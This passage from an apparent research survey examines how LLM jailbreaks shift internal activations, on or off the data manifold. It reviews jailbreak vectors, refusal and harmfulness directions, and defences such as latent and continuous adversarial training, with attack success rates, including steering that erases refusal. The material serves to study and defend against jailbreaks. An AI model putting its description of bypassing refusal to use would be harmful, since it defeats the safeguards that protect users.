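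A jailbreak can be improbable text and still carry an ordinary feature. *Between the Bars* calls optimised jailbreaks "bugs" that induce "features", meaning that text far outside the distribution causes a structured change inside the model. In *Talking Nonsense*, prompts that made a model write a sentence from Wikipedia often contained fragments such as "wiki", although the sentence itself never did. If suffixes work like this, the text is off the manifold but the activations that matter may not be. One could test this for the point-by-point suffix by checking whether its activations lie among those that a plain request for a numbered list produces.

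## The case that jailbreaks move along the manifold

The on-manifold view starts from the fact that many working jailbreaks are readable text. Ball and colleagues list 13 effective types in the final version of their study, published in 2026, and only one depends on gibberish. On this view, a model represents a readable jailbreak much as it represents other fluent text, so the activation stays in the typical region. The framing makes the prompt resemble a harmless request, which weakens the model's internal signal of harm, and the model answers. If so, refusal has failed to generalise, which is also how Stutz and colleagues explain on-manifold errors in image classifiers.

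But *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (2024) argues that handwritten and machine-written jailbreaks are far from natural text even when every sentence is well formed, because someone crafted them to defeat the model. For example, a request wrapped in several paragraphs of rules for a fictional character is fluent, but few people write anything like it. The paper therefore studies prompts that ordinary users could plausibly write. Harmful answers to these prompts would be clearer cases of on-manifold failure than harmful answers to a contrived role-play.

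### Movement toward harmless requests

Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, measured how far jailbreaks move activations toward those of harmless requests. They ran 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, similar in length and format, through four chat models and recorded the final-layer activation at the last token. They found the plane in which these activations vary most and drew a line in it from the centre of the harmful group to the centre of the harmless one.

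The table shows the average position of other prompts along this line, with the harmful centre at 0% and the harmless centre at 100%. The percentages are calculated from the distances that Lin and colleagues report. For each kind of attack, the table lists failed attempts first, then successful ones.

| | Plain harmful requests | Optimised suffixes | Readable prompts from automated search | Fluent prompts written by another language model |
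|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6% | 20%, 50% | 17%, 49% | 59%, 68% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1% | 17%, 53% | 35%, 51% | 55%, 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28% | 45%, 48% | 41%, 53% | 61%, 64% |
| Gemma 7B | 10% | 49%, 52% | 23%, 45% | 57%, 55% |

Successful attempts moved farther than failed ones in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was the fluent prompts on Gemma 7B, whose activations differ little between harmful and harmless requests. That difference accounts for only 8% of the variance in Gemma's activations, compared with at least 43% in Llama 2 7B. Lin and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's lack of explicit safety training.

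The same numbers also pose two problems for the on-manifold picture. First, successful jailbreaks stopped on average between 45% and 68% of the way along the line, which places them between the two groups rather than at the centre of the harmless one. The experiments on averaged activations showed that the space between two groups of natural activations can be empty. Second, the failed fluent prompts moved farther than the successful suffixes in all four models, so position on the line cannot alone determine whether a jailbreak works.

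One reason for this may be that a prompt can move toward harmless requests by becoming harmless itself. Lin and colleagues give the example of a suffix that tells the model to forget the request and tell a joke. The model complies, but the attack fails because the answer contains nothing harmful. Rewriting a request in fluent language can also remove the harm, though less obviously.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether moving activations along this line causes jailbreaks to succeed more often. When they gave an automated search this goal, the success rate of suffixes on Llama 2 13B rose from 26% to 62%. This is better evidence than the averages in the table, because the researchers chose the direction in advance. But the search's goal did not limit movement in other directions, so the resulting activations may be far from those of any natural text.

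*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues) found a similar shift with a different method. The researchers trained probes to tell safe prompts from harmful ones, then applied them to seven kinds of jailbreak on five models. The jailbreaks shifted activations toward the safe side. They also strengthened the components that promote agreeable replies and weakened those that promote refusals. The researchers used several types of probe, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one type. However, any such probe classifies every activation as safe or harmful, even one that resembles neither.

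Studies that track activations through the layers report opposite paths. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* reports that jailbreaks start near harmful requests and move into benign neighbourhoods in later layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports the reverse in Llama 2 7B, where successful jailbreaks look harmless at layer 5 and lie entirely in the harmful region by layer 15. The choice of layers may explain part of the conflict, since layer 15 is only about halfway through the model and a jailbreak could still approach the benign prompts after that, but it does not explain why the findings differ in the early layers.

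The second of these studies relies on two-dimensional plots with 150 prompts per category. Gao and colleagues found that such plots can change completely when the sample grows. *NeuroBreak* (2025) adds that standard methods for reducing activations to two dimensions don't guarantee that differences relevant to safety will be visible.

### What jailbreak vectors have in common

Ball and colleagues measured the effect of each type of jailbreak by comparing requests with and without it. For jailbreak type $j$, they took the activation at the end of the instruction for both versions of each request and averaged the differences:

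$$v_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D}\left(a_i^{\text{jailbreak}} - a_i^{\text{plain}}\right).$$

Here $D$ is a set of 282 requests, and the activations come from a middle layer of the model. The result, $v_j$, is the jailbreak vector for that type. Both prompts in a pair contain the same request, so most of the effect of the request's subject cancels out.

If two types of jailbreak change the activations in similar ways, their vectors should point in similar directions. In the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, the average cosine similarity between the vectors ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, whereas two random directions in thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0. Ball and colleagues also tested two control vectors, one for an unsuccessful translation into Italian and one for happiness, and both were much less similar to the jailbreak vectors.

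Next, the researchers tested whether a vector from one type of jailbreak could stop jailbreaks of another type. For each type, they took 20 jailbreaks that had worked and subtracted a jailbreak vector from the activations at every token, with all vectors scaled to the same length. Vectors from other types reduced the success rate substantially in every model, and Qwen 14B went back to refusing consistently. The vector for gibberish suffixes also stopped readable jailbreaks. Subtracting a random vector of the same length was much less effective, and it often added noise where a jailbreak vector produced a direct refusal. Later tests on three Llama models with stronger safety training gave similar results for the few jailbreaks that worked on them.

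Ball and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks may exploit a common mechanism. The transfer between jailbreak types supports this, but it could have another explanation. In three of the four models (all except MPT 7B), the jailbreak vectors point away from the harmfulness direction, so subtracting one adds harmfulness back. Arditi and colleagues showed that adding a similar direction makes a model refuse even a question about yoga. A large enough push toward refusal might therefore stop a jailbreak regardless of how it worked.

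The drop in harmfulness that effective jailbreaks cause in most of the models is not all that their vectors share. When Ball and colleagues removed the harmfulness direction from the jailbreak vectors, the vectors became only slightly less similar to each other. A simple calculation shows how this can happen even if the drop is large. Suppose two jailbreak vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6 and each has a similarity of −0.4 with the harmfulness direction. Without that direction, their similarity is

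$$\frac{0.6 - 0.4^2}{1 - 0.4^2} \approx 0.52.$$

So most of what the vectors share is something other than a drop in harmfulness, and nobody has identified it. It could be part of the mechanism, or it could arise only because most jailbreaks surround a request with extra instructions. The two controls don't rule out the second possibility, because neither the translation control nor the happiness control adds instructions.

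### Whether the model still registers the harm

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) distinguished a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction and found that some jailbreaks reduce the refusal signal while leaving the model's internal judgement of harm in place. For these jailbreaks, the on-manifold argument's assumption that the model stops registering them as harmful is false. Steering also supports the distinction, since adding the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while adding the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing that judgement.

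This makes the results of Ball and colleagues harder to interpret. They checked their harmfulness direction by adding it to harmless questions and confirming that the model refused. A direction that represents refusal would pass the same test, so part of the drop they measured may be a drop in refusal.

A jailbreak that reduces only one of the two signals might also produce an unusual combination of them. *HARC* (2026) finds that in Llama 3.1 8B the two directions differ most in the late layers, and points out that when they are nearly perpendicular, an input can activate one without the other. But on ordinary requests to a safety-trained model, the two signals probably rise and fall together. Suppose their correlation is 0.95, and a jailbreak leaves harmfulness one standard deviation above average and refusal one below. Neither value is remarkable on its own, but the Mahalanobis distance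 of the pair is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{1-0.95}} \approx 6.3,$$

which is far outside the normal range for two coordinates. A jailbreak can therefore look typical along the harmfulness axis and along the refusal axis and still be an outlier in the plane that contains both.

### Predicting success across 35 methods

If all jailbreaks worked through one mechanism, a probe trained to recognise successful ones should also recognise those from a new method. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* with 10,800 jailbreak attempts built from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods. They ran the attempts on five models and trained probes to predict from the prompt's last activation whether each attempt would succeed.

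On new attempts that used methods from the training data, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three of the models and at least 70% of the time for the other two. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful methods out of the training data in turn. On the omitted methods, linear probes averaged 79% accuracy for Ministral 8B and 62% to 64% for the two Llama models, but only 47% for Gemma 7B and 41% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Non-linear probes did about as well overall. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different methods exploit different features of a prompt.

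Large differences in how well the methods worked could explain part of this result. On Ministral, the median success rate was 26% and the highest was over 90%. A probe could therefore score well just by recognising the method. If one method works 90% of the time and another 10%, a probe that predicts success for the first and failure for the second is right 90% of the time, even though it uses no information about why either works. Such a probe would be useless on a method it had never seen, even if all the methods shared a mechanism. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes could not capture.

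The probes did, however, find features that affect the models' behaviour. Kirch and colleagues used them to guide changes to the activations on 100 plain harmful requests, while keeping the models' general knowledge roughly intact. Without changes, the models complied with 21% of the requests on average. Changes guided by a small non-linear probe raised this to 41% or lowered it to 5%. With a linear probe, the rates were 28% and 15%. The non-linear probe's larger effect suggests that a single direction is not enough to describe what makes jailbreaks succeed.

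The two studies can both be right, since Ball and colleagues tested whether reversing a jailbreak's average effect restores refusal, while Kirch and colleagues tested whether one can predict which attempts will work. If jailbreak vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.49 to 0.66 and their remaining parts are perpendicular to each other, the shared part makes up 49% to 66% of their squared length. The other third to half is specific to each jailbreak type and may decide whether an attempt succeeds.

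### Several regions instead of one

In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B's activations on seven families of jailbreak, including role-play, requests written in cipher, translations and optimised suffixes. They plotted these activations in three dimensions alongside those from four sets of benign prompts and from XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The jailbreak families differed in position and spread, and some overlapped with benign prompts, including those from XSTest.

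The separation between families is more informative than their overlap. Groups that are apart in a linear projection must also be apart in the full space, because a projection can't move points farther apart. But groups that overlap in three dimensions can still be far apart in the other 4,093. The plots are therefore good evidence that jailbreaks occupy more than one region, but weak evidence that any of those regions is typical. Dang and colleagues caution that the plots don't settle whether a single safety direction exists in the full space.

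Their tests of existing defences are consistent with jailbreaks moving activations into several different regions. CAST, which steers the model with a precomputed vector, blocked every role-play jailbreak on Llama 3.1 8B but none of the enciphered requests. InferAligner, which also uses a precomputed vector, blocked 92% of the optimised suffixes but none of the enciphered requests. If every jailbreak moved the activations in the same way, one correction should have worked on all of them. But a defence might also fail on enciphered requests because the model doesn't represent them as harmful at the layer where the defence acts.

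This spread is compatible with jailbreaks moving along the manifold, because natural text also occupies many regions, and refusal could fail in several of them for different reasons. The spread is harder to reconcile with the stronger claim that all jailbreaks move toward one centre of harmless requests.

### The directions that these studies leave out

All the evidence for movement toward harmless requests comes from measurements along one or a few directions. An activation in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 coordinates, and the plane that Lin and colleagues used captures only 50% of the variance among their plain requests. It could capture much less of the variance among jailbreaks, because the researchers chose it without using any jailbreak activations and so could have missed a direction in which only jailbreaks move.

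To see what such a plot can miss, suppose natural activations have a standard deviation of 5 in each of 100 directions and 0.5 in each of the remaining 3,996. The 100 directions roughly represent the tangent space, and the rest roughly represent the normal space. Two jailbreaks each move an activation 39.5 toward the harmless centre, the average for successful suffixes on Llama 2 7B, and 30 at right angles to that. The sideways movement is in the tangent space for one jailbreak and in the normal space for the other.

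Both jailbreaks land on the same point of the line, and both have moved the activation by 49.6 in total. But the sideways movement is 6 standard deviations for the first jailbreak and 60 for the second. If the activation began at a typical Mahalanobis distance of 64, then leaving aside the movement along the line, the new distances are about

$$\sqrt{64^2+6^2} \approx 64.3 \quad \text{and} \quad \sqrt{64^2+60^2} \approx 87.7.$$

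The first is within the normal range, and the second is far outside it.

Splitting a real displacement takes more care, because the manifold may curve. Moving a quarter of the way round a circle of radius 10 takes a point 10 units along its original tangent and 10 units at right angles to it. Half the squared length of this displacement appears to be off the circle, although the point never left it. A better method is to find a natural activation $p$ close to the jailbreak's activation $z$ and split the displacement between those two. *Identifying Neural State Changes due to Gain versus Off-Manifold Displacement* (2026) does this for neural activity in general and separates the normal part into two further parts:

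$$z - p = r_{\text{tangent}} + r_{\text{gain}} + r_{\text{off}}.$$

The gain part comes from scaling the whole activation, and $r_{\text{off}}$ is what remains. The method estimates the tangent space from the main directions of variation in centred data.

A change in an activation's length matters less in a language model than its size suggests, because most transformers normalise each component's input. An activation that is 20% longer but points the same way has nearly the same effect on the next component. A jailbreak that only changed the length would therefore count as off-manifold by ordinary distance but might have little effect on the model.

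No study discussed here reports both the tangent and normal parts of a jailbreak's displacement in the raw activations. The work by Lin and colleagues, the probes of He and colleagues and the plots of Dang and colleagues measure only movement within a chosen set of directions. *TrajGuard* (2026) also has this limit, because it calculates Mahalanobis distance from benign and harmful activations only inside a subspace of their main directions. The orthogonal shift that Ball, Hasrati and colleagues measured combines the tangent and normal parts.

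Comparing neighbours can have the same blind spot. The trajectory method describes a prompt by the ranking of its nearest benign neighbours at each layer. Suppose an activation is 10 from one reference prompt and 12 from another, then moves 50 in a direction perpendicular to all the reference activations. The distances become

$$\sqrt{10^2+50^2} \approx 51.0 \quad \text{and} \quad \sqrt{12^2+50^2} \approx 51.4.$$

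The ranking is unchanged even though the activation is now far from both, so a jailbreak can appear to be near benign prompts after leaving the manifold. Still, on Llama 2 7B the method detected 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary benign prompts. This suggests that activations change unusually from layer to layer even for jailbreaks that end up near benign prompts.

Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring how far fluent jailbreaks push activations off the manifold, in *Hiding in Plain Text*. They trained a small network to turn each activation into two shorter vectors, one for the goal of the request and one for its framing. They used about 1,200 benign prompts to find the main directions in which ordinary framings vary, then scored new prompts by how much of the framing vector lay outside those directions. In a version that also chose the best layer,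 this score identified jailbreaks with 74% to 94% accuracy, depending on the model. So at least in this representation, many fluent jailbreaks have a substantial part outside the region of benign prompts.

It is unclear how far this applies to the raw activations. Farzam and colleagues trained the network on pairs of prompts that differed in framing, including framings taken from jailbreaks, and this training may have enlarged differences that are small in the model itself. A high score also only shows that a framing is unlike those of the benign prompts in the sample. A harmless request for a film script might score highly if the sample contained no such requests.

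*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) provides similar evidence for prompts found by automated search. Their Mahalanobis distances, computed over features from several layers, differed clearly from those of both harmless and plain harmful requests. The features are strongly correlated across layers, so a prompt can have an ordinary value at each layer and still be an outlier across all the layers together, as in the example of harmfulness and refusal. But the distance is a single number and doesn't separate movement along the manifold from movement off it.

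A successful jailbreak usually produces a fluent and relevant answer, which is indirect evidence that it moves activations along the manifold. *How to track your tangent space* describes work by Wurgaft and colleagues in which steering along the manifold changed a model's choices smoothly, while steering off it could destroy fluency. A fluent answer therefore suggests that the activation hasn't moved far in directions that disrupt the model. But Korznikov and colleagues pushed activations well outside the natural range with hardly any loss of general knowledge, so a coherent answer doesn't prove that the activation stayed on the manifold.

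## Latent adversarial training under each picture

If jailbreaks push activations into regions where the model never learned to refuse, a developer could move activations there during training and teach the model to refuse. Latent adversarial training (LAT) does roughly this. An automated adversary changes the model's activations on a harmful request until the model starts to comply, and training then updates the weights so that the model refuses despite the change.

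If jailbreaks move activations along the data manifold rather than off it, latent adversarial training should help less, unless the adversary's changes also follow the manifold. The training could also make the model refuse more harmless requests, because those requests may produce some of the activations on which the model learns to refuse.

### The training loop

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the objective as

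$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the part of the model up to some layer, $g_\theta$ is the rest, $x_i$ is a prompt and $y_i$ is the desired reply. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is large when the model gives the desired reply a low probability. The adversary picks a perturbation $\delta_i$, no longer than $\epsilon$, that makes the loss as large as possible. The training picks weights $\theta$ that make this worst case as small as possible. Neither problem has an exact solution in practice, so the training alternates between them:

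1. Run the model on a harmful request and add a perturbation to the residual stream at the prompt's tokens.
2. Calculate how the adversary's loss would change with each coordinate of the perturbation, and take a small step in the direction that helps the adversary.
3. If the perturbation is now longer than $\epsilon$, shrink it back to that length. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
4. Keep the perturbation in place and update the weights so that the model refuses in spite of it.
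5. Update the weights on ordinary requests as well, without any perturbation, so that the model stays useful.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, usually got better results from perturbing several layers than one, and settled on four evenly spaced layers, each with its own perturbation limit. The basic recipe has changed little. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), which uses LAT to stop models from leaking information, perturbs four layers between about 20% and 90% of the model's depth, with eight gradient steps and a perturbation limit of 2.0.

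### What the adversary aims for

In untargeted LAT, the adversary pushes the model away from the desired reply without aiming for any other. Casper and colleagues designed it for failures that developers have not found yet, and did not test it on jailbreaks. They compared it with training on perturbed inputs and training on randomly perturbed activations. In most of their tests on an image classifier, a text classifier and Llama 2 7B, LAT gave the best trade-off between performance on ordinary data and robustness to unfamiliar attacks or planted backdoors. In some runs on Llama 2, however, all three kinds of training strengthened a planted backdoor, although the training data contained no examples of its trigger.

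In targeted LAT, the adversary aims for a particular harmful reply. Sheshadri and colleagues pair each harmful request $x$ with a harmful reply $y_h$ and a refusal $y_r$. The adversary minimises

$$-\log P_\theta(y_h \mid x, \delta) - \log\big(1 - P_\theta(y_r \mid x, \delta)\big),$$

which makes the harmful reply likely and the refusal unlikely. The weight update minimises the same expression with the two replies swapped, plus a term for ordinary requests.

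A third method, often called continuous adversarial training (CAT), perturbs the token embeddings before the first layer. The perturbed embeddings generally match no token in the vocabulary, just as the perturbed activations in LAT almost never match those of any prompt.

### Results on Llama 3 8B

Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B once with ordinary refusal training and once with refusal training that also perturbed the embeddings and the residual stream. The table shows attack success rates, then accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

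| | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Optimised suffixes | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Fluent prompts refined by another language model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacks that supply the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Many examples in the prompt, with an optimised suffix | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
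| MMLU accuracy | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

The perturbations improved robustness to every attack that refusal training had not already stopped, and lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 percentage points. But refusal training alone accounted for most of the improvement on optimised suffixes. The table also doesn't isolate the effect of the latent perturbations, because the researchers combined them with embedding perturbations.

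The measured success rate of the fluent prompts depends heavily on the automated judge. It rose from 8.9% to 54% on the original model when Sheshadri and colleagues used a different judge. Testing by hand, they also found that a fluent question framed as schoolwork could still jailbreak the trained model.

The untargeted version did about as well or slightly worse against most of these attacks, but much worse against optimised suffixes and attacks that supply the start of the reply. However, it reduced general performance less. The main practical advantage of both versions is that they take less compute. On Llama 2 7B, training on suffixes found by automated search took more than 700 times as many passes through the model as training with perturbations.

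Later comparisons are less favourable to LAT. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi et al., 2026) compares LAT on four models with a defence that steers activations while the model runs. LAT reached a higher level of safety on three of the models. On Llama 3.1 8B the two defences were about equally safe, but LAT lowered a combined measure of knowledge, instruction-following and fluency much more. LAT also had the advantage of more training data.

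Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that earlier forms of LAT are too narrow because each step trains the model against a single perturbation that produces one kind of harmful reply. Their adversary learns several directions at once. It adds each direction to the activations at an early layer, averages the resulting shift at a later layer over a batch of harmful requests, and makes these average shifts the columns of a matrix $C$. It then maximises the nuclear norm of $C$, the sum of its singular values, which favours shifts that differ from each other. For example, two shifts of length 1 have a nuclear norm of 2 if they are perpendicular but $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ if they are identical. Chen and colleagues report more varied harmful replies during training and better robustness to jailbreaks afterwards.

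More variety should help under either picture. It would cover more directions off the manifold, and perhaps more of the separate regions where Dang and colleagues found different families of jailbreaks. But the objective rewards any large shift, including shifts that no natural text would cause.

### Where the perturbations point

Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions and the manifold has 100. A random direction then has on average

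$$\frac{100}{4096} \approx 2.4\%$$

of its squared length within the manifold. A random perturbation of length 2 would move the activation about 0.31 along the manifold and 1.98 away from it.

LAT's perturbations are not random, because they follow the gradient. If the model is equally sensitive in every direction, the expected share is still 2.4%. If it is $k$ times as sensitive to each direction along the manifold as to each direction off it, a single gradient step has a share of

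$$\frac{100k^2}{100k^2 + 3996},$$

which reaches one half when $k$ is about 6.3. Natural text varies along the manifold, so training might well make a model more sensitive there. In image classifiers, though, Shamir and colleagues found that the share was only 3% to 7%.

None of the LAT studies discussed here reports this share for a language model, so the evidence about where the perturbations point is indirect. Casper and colleagues clipped perturbed activations to the range of values in the current batch, to reduce the risk of moving them to an irrelevant part of the space. Clipping rules out extreme values but not unnatural combinations of ordinary ones. They also tried measuring the perturbations' length in a way that accounts for how much each unit's activations vary, but this made no clear difference to the results.

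Gu and colleagues fine-tuned models layer by layer against perturbations normalised to match the statistics of the model's own activations. This improved robustness to changes in the activations without harming general performance. But an activation can match those statistics and still be off the manifold, as Finlayson and colleagues showed with artificial activations.

Sheshadri and colleagues came closest to a direct test, in an experiment that tried to make Llama 2 7B forget the Harry Potter books. They found the main directions in which activations varied across text from the books and a generic rewrite of it, then rescaled the space so that activations varied equally along each direction. They limited the length of the adversary's perturbation in this rescaled space, then converted the perturbation back to the original space.

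Rescaling can change the direction of a perturbation a great deal. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 5 in each of 100 directions and 0.5 in each of the other 3,996. A random perturbation in the rescaled space, converted back, has on average

$$\frac{100 \times 5^2}{100 \times 5^2 + 3996 \times 0.5^2} \approx 71\%$$

of its squared length in the first 100 directions, instead of 2.4%.

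The reshaped perturbations were less effective at removing knowledge of the books. The table shows how familiar the model still seemed with the books, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the prompt contained a summary of the series or a jailbreak. Each pair of figures is the score without LAT, then with it.

| | Ordinary perturbations | Reshaped perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with a summary | 0.116, 0.039 | 0.130, 0.119 |
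| Prompt with a jailbreak | 0.066, 0.034 | 0.052, 0.050 |
| MMLU accuracy | 45.6%, 43.9% | 43.2%, 44.0% |

This is what one would expect if perturbations that leave the manifold caused much of LAT's benefit and many of its drawbacks. The comparison is confounded, because the researchers also restricted which weight changes training could make, and the reshaped adversary may simply have been weaker. Forgetting a series of books is also a different task from refusing harmful requests.

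Some forms of LAT compute a direction from natural activations instead of searching for one. Chen and colleagues describe methods that shift the activations of harmful requests by the difference between the average harmless and average harmful activation. This makes sense under the on-manifold picture because it imitates the movement that Lin and colleagues measured in jailbreaks. But if the manifold is curved, a straight shift can still leave it. Chen and colleagues also argue that the shift mostly makes the model comply directly, without the variety of real jailbreaks.

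### Why unreachable activations can help against prompts

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that real inputs cannot produce every activation on which LAT trains, and they see this as an advantage. Let $B$ be the set of activations within $\epsilon$ of a request's activation, and let $A$ be the part of $B$ that prompts can reach. The worst loss in $A$ can't exceed the worst loss in $B$:

$$\max_{a \in A} \mathcal{L}(a) \le \max_{b \in B} \mathcal{L}(b).$$

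If training makes the model refuse everywhere in $B$, it also refuses at every reachable activation in $B$, so nobody has to find the prompts that produce those activations.

This argument has two gaps. The gradient search may miss the worst perturbation, so the model may not refuse everywhere in $B$. A jailbreak's activation may also lie outside $B$. Even a suffix, which leaves the request intact, adds tokens that the reply can attend to directly, whereas LAT perturbs only the activations of tokens already in the prompt.

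Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give a mathematical account for embedding perturbations. They study a much simplified transformer, with one layer of linear attention, that receives $N$ worked examples of a linear regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. During training, an adversary may change the embedding of each example by up to $\epsilon$. In the test, an attacker may change the last $m$ examples themselves, each by up to $\rho$. Fu and Wang prove that the expected error under attack is at most

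$$\mathcal{O}\left(\frac{\left(1 + m\rho^2/N^2\right)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}\right) + \mathcal{O}(1),$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. If the smallest is 1 and the matrix stays the same, raising $\epsilon$ from 0 to 2 divides the first term by 17. The intuition is that the embedding turns any small change to an example into a limited change to its embedding, which training with a large enough $\epsilon$ has already covered.

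The theorem explains how training in one space can protect another, but it leaves out the discrete tokens that make some activations unreachable. Its inputs are continuous vectors with at least as many dimensions as the embeddings. As long as no singular value is zero, changing the input can produce any change in the embedding, so every embedding is reachable. For real models, the argument has to rely on continuity. If a model firmly refuses at an unreachable activation, it also refuses at reachable activations close enough to it, but the theorem doesn't establish how close the nearest reachable activations are.

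The same equations show how robustness can reduce usefulness. For a fixed embedding matrix, the trained model's predictions shrink towards zero as $\epsilon$ grows. A model that always predicts zero is completely robust to changes in the examples, but it is useless.

Fu and Wang's experiments on real models show a milder version of this. The table gives the success rates of two attacks before and after CAT, and how often a judge preferred the model's answers over a reference model's on ordinary questions.

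| | Optimised suffixes | Fluent prompts refined by another language model | Preferred over the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 75%, 7% | 56%, 12% | 91%, 16% |
| Vicuna 7B | 85%, 13% | 64%, 8% | 77%, 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71%, 21% | 46%, 15% | 91%, 77% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41%, 24% | 24%, 13% | 87%, 68% |

Mistral became so much worse at answering ordinary questions that its robustness is hard to interpret. Qwen kept most of its usefulness, and fluent jailbreaks still succeeded against it two thirds less often. So training on vectors that match no text can protect a model against fluent jailbreaks, which would be unexpected if off-manifold training helped only against off-manifold attacks.

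Fu and Wang also used the theorem to improve the method, by penalising embedding matrices whose singular values differ too much. The penalty raised Vicuna's preference rate from 37% to 65%, but it also doubled the success rate of the fluent prompts from 8% to 16%. It made Llama 2 more robust with little downside, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's preference rate from 46% to 30%.

### A model that resisted a text attack but not steering

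Mishra and colleagues gave 572 harmful requests to Llama 3 8B and to a version trained with latent adversarial training (LAT). They used both a text attack that any user could carry out and steering against refusal.

| | No attack | Text attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.038 | 0.928 | 0.990 |
| Llama 3 8B with LAT | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.910 |

Latent adversarial training stopped the text attack completely but hardly affected steering. A model can evidently resist a prompt without refusing at every activation off the manifold. Mishra and colleagues conclude that evaluations should report vulnerability to text attacks and vulnerability to steering separately.

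LAT trains the model on altered activations, but it limits the length of its perturbations and, in the version by Sheshadri and colleagues, applies them only to the prompt. Steering also changes the activations of every token in the reply, and can make larger changes than LAT allows, which may be why it still worked. The figure of 0.910 may be too high, because Mishra and colleagues searched the replies for set phrases, a method that can count nonsense as compliance.

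In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in Llama 2 7B. They computed a refusal direction for each of three versions of the model, erased it from that version's activations, and counted how many of 520 harmful requests it still refused. The version trained with embedding perturbations refused 38%, the original 20%, and the version trained with LAT 17%. The difference between the last two is within sampling error, so LAT had not made refusal any harder to erase.

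But LAT had changed how the model represented refusal. Abbas and colleagues took the differences between the activations of paired harmful and harmless requests and measured how much of their variance lay in the two main directions. The share was 74% after LAT, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% after training on embedding perturbations. Erasing the direction from the LAT model was also the most effective choice in all three versions. Learning to resist perturbations may have led the model to represent refusal more compactly, which helps an attacker who can edit activations but not necessarily one who can only write prompts.

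### Distributional Adversarial Training

Mishra and colleagues tried only one text attack on the LAT model. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, found that models trained with LAT or CAT still fail on natural prompts. They attribute this to the training data. Each perturbation stays close to a training prompt, but a request translated into another language or put in the past tense may be far from all of them.

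Hu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of prompt. A data-specific prompt would be likely to precede a harmful reply in natural text. Such prompts tend to work on many models because different models learn from much of the same text. A model-specific prompt is unlikely to precede a harmful reply in natural text but elicits one from a particular model. They place most optimised suffixes in this second group. The distinction resembles the one between on-manifold and off-manifold attacks, but it concerns the probability of text rather than the position of activations.

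Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT) adds data-specific prompts to the training set. Finding them means working backwards from a harmful reply to the prompts that might have led to it. Ordinary language models are poorly suited to this because they write from left to right. A diffusion language model learns to fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, so it can fill in the prompt when given the reply.

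Hu and colleagues did this for 100 harmful behaviours. They sampled 1,000 prompts for each, tried them on the model they wanted to protect, and kept the 16 that produced the most harmful replies. They then ran CAT on these 1,600 prompts with an effectively unlimited perturbation length, so only the number of gradient steps limited the adversary.

They justify the method with a bound. Let $R_{\text{pop}}$ be the model's average worst-case loss over the prompts that precede harmful replies in natural text, and $R_{\text{diff}}$ the same average over prompts from the diffusion model. Suppose the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$. Suppose also that, averaged over harmful replies $y$, the total variation distance between the natural prompts for $y$ and the diffusion model's prompts is at most $\varepsilon$. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions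 give to any set of prompts. Then

$$\lvert R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{diff}} \rvert \le 2M\varepsilon.$$

In this formula $\varepsilon$ is the diffusion model's error, not the length of a perturbation. If the loss lies between $-M$ and $M$, then for a given reply, swapping one distribution of prompts for the other changes the average loss by at most $2M$ times the distance between the distributions. Averaging over replies proves the result. If $M$ is 5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the two losses differ by at most 1.

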